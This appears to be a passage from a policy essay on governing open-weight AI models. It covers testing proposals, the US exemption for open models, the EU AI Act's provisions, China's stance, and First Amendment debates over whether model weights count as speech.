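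In the framework by Tse and colleagues, an assessor considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model is too risky when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. This is a matter of judgement, so two honest assessors could put the same model in different zones. The amount of scrutiny also depends on how the model compares with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them gets the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one that equals them gets standardised tests, and one well below them gets a simplified check.

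Tse and colleagues would treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, whereas Amodei wants testing to determine whether open models are riskier. The two positions are compatible if testers examine each model in the form an attacker could obtain. They would test a hosted model with its safeguards on, but would remove an open model's refusals and fine-tune it before testing. A single limit on acceptable risk would then allow a lower level of dangerous ability in open models than in hosted ones, without a separate rule against openness.

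Anthropic's proposal would exempt less capable models entirely, including most of those from start-ups and universities. Its biggest weakness is its limited geographical reach. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective and would need the Chinese government's support. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks with AI. Without that cooperation, American developers would pay for testing while attackers downloaded untested models from elsewhere. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* would require a review before any developer, American or foreign, releases a frontier model in the United States. That would cover American hosts and repositories, but not downloads from a foreign website.

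The Manhattan Institute's plan is the only one of the five designed to increase the number of releases. American developers have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, an exemption from competition law that would let them cooperate against theft and distillation. Under the plan, developers that use the exemption would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Businesses could then plan around American models, and competition among hosts would push prices down towards the cost of computing.

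The plan requires models that are strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the developers' intellectual property. The Manhattan Institute accepts that few models may meet all three conditions. The best Chinese models are only months behind the closed frontier, so an American release would have to be fairly recent to compete, and testers know least about the dangers of the newest models. A fixed schedule would also pressure the evaluators, so they would need the power to miss a date without penalty.

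The signatories of the industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) compare open weights to open-source software, on which generations of American engineers have built. They argue that AI leadership depends more on a strong open ecosystem than on any single frontier model, and they want to tie protections to demonstrated harm. *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar case and argues that government restrictions are currently a greater risk than open models. An early restriction does impose burdens immediately, while the harm it is meant to prevent may never happen.

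Waiting for demonstrated harm works well for products that a company can recall, but not for published weights. Defenders of openness reasonably reply that closed models can reveal the harm first. The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, and accepts waiting until the problem is clear before anyone puts political effort into a ban. If closed models caused serious harm, regulators would have some months to act before open models caught up. But safeguards on closed models block some of the misuse that would serve as a warning, so six months without serious harm would be only weak evidence that the same ability is harmless without those safeguards.

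### The rules in December 2026

The United States has no general rule requiring developers to test a model before publishing its weights. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary programme through which companies can give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration finished the details in August, but Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that it does not plan to publish them. Most of what outsiders know about the programme's scope comes from anonymous sources.

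Those sources agree that open-weight models are exempt but differ on whose models the exemption covers. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, reports that officials told American companies at a White House meeting on 4 August that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not be subject to testing. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the exemption covers open models in general. Mark MacCarthy, in Tech Policy Press, also concluded that it seems to include American models, such as those from Meta and the start-up Reflection AI.

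The difference matters most for American developers, because a voluntary American programme couldn't have compelled Moonshot or DeepSeek to take part. For closed models, the government's requests have gone well beyond 30 days of access. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before*, citing The Guardian, reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at first, with officials approving access customer by customer.

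Congress has not settled the matter. According to the blogger thezvi's provisional summary in *AI #179 Part 2*, the FRONTIER Act would create an emergency power to shut down models and a licensing scheme for companies with very large revenues and AI spending. A shutdown order could stop a hosted service but not private copies of an open model. Some critics feared that a regulator could later lower the thresholds enough to cover developers of open models. thezvi replies that no law can deal with catastrophic risks while also letting anyone publish any open model regardless of what the government decides. This is correct for models that could cause a catastrophe, but it leaves open where legislators should set the thresholds and how easily officials should be able to change them.

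The EU also exempts open models from some rules, unless they pose systemic risk. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, providers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

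Providers of open models with systemic risk have the same main duties as providers of closed ones. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, acknowledges that developers can't easily monitor a model after publishing it. Özcan and colleagues explain that it therefore emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users. A company that significantly changes a model's abilities or risks can become a provider with its own duties, but this will not deter someone who modifies a model anonymously.

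The EU's approach is more proportionate than a blanket exemption because it exempts developers from paperwork only when the danger is small. But it relies mainly on the compute threshold to find the dangerous models, so it could miss an efficiently trained one like R1. The Act's enforcement powers also work poorly for open weights. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the provider of an open-weight model can only take down its own files.

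China has encouraged open weights but has not promised to keep doing so. Webster notes that President Xi praised open source in a July 2026 speech, but also called for stronger risk awareness and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster concludes that Beijing supports both aims and has not decided how to balance them. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues had already warned in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) that state support, which played a substantial role in the success of Chinese open models, might not continue.

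The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead it to do so, because anyone in China who tries to reach a large audience online faces identity checks and surveillance, with or without AI. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible reason. The Commerce Ministry's October draft on technology exports may give officials a legal tool to block publication, although its effect on open weights is uncertain. Foreign governments therefore shouldn't base policy on the assumption that Chinese developers will always publish their best models, or that they will soon stop.

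### Whether to exempt models that nobody can recall

The American exemption seems backwards, since it spares open-weight models from review even though a mistake in releasing one is permanent. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* defends the exemption by arguing that officials can review a closed model as a well-defined product. Its developer controls the specific model, its safeguards, its servers and the date when customers get access, whereas an open-weight model changes once other people start to modify it. The article also points out that the recent break-ins involved closed models, and argues that this calls for better containment by their developers rather than a federal review of every downloadable model.

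There are other arguments for the exemption. A review that only American developers undergo could slow them down while Chinese releases continue. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a conference in August that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours, and that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. Officials should also have a rough idea of what to expect from open models if each one trails a closed model that the government has already examined.

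These are good reasons to exempt most open models, but not the most capable ones. An open-weight model is a fixed file before publication, so it is at least as well defined as a hosted one. Testers can't predict exactly how people will modify it later, but they can make the most dangerous modifications themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The review of an earlier closed model is a useful warning, but officials can't learn from it whether this open model has the same abilities, or how useful the model would be without safeguards to an attacker. A voluntary review of up to 30 days costs a developer little compared with training a frontier model. Even if only one American open model a year were capable enough to need review, the government would have a chance to warn hospitals and software companies before the weights were released.

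### Free speech

Any American rule that went further and required a licence to publish weights would have to survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts have not decided whether weights count as speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argued that weights mainly work as instructions for machines, whereas people also use source code to express ideas to each other. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly says that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

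Other lawyers disagree. A contributor to Lawfare argued that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because developers make them from human expression. Restrictions would then face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that they are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position, accepting that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional but not that the First Amendment rules out safety laws in general.

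The closest precedent is incomplete. In the 1990s, Berkeley student Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program online, but the government classified strong encryption as a munition and required him to get a licence. SAN recounts how a judge ruled that code is speech, and how a federal appeals panel found the publishing restrictions unconstitutional in 1999. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but never finished because the government loosened the rules first. Bernstein's program was also source code that people could read. Nobody can read a trillion weights in the same way, so a court could accept his argument and still reject a similar one about a model.

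The reason for a restriction could matter as much as the status of weights. The Manhattan Institute's list of risks includes the Chinese Communist Party's views, and CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated those views four times as often as American models did. If the government banned a model for the opinions in its answers, it would be targeting ideas. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. A rule aimed at faulty code or help with cyberattacks would be much easier to defend.

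Licensing raises a further problem because American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, or stopping speech before it happens. *Gov’t hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), from the free-speech newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea, called the June order against Fable 5 a prior restraint and criticised the government for not revealing the threat or its legal authority.

The speech protections that Vagle wants in any licensing scheme could follow those in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case about film censorship. The ruling required the censor to decide within a short, fixed time. To stop a film, the censor had to go to court and prove its case, and the court had to rule promptly. A similar rule for weights could give the government 30 days to test a model, after which the developer could publish unless officials had taken evidence of a specific danger to a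 judge. This would also protect developers from political favouritism and indefinite delay. But if the government missed the deadline, the developer could publish by default, so government testers would need staff, hardware and security clearances before a model arrived.
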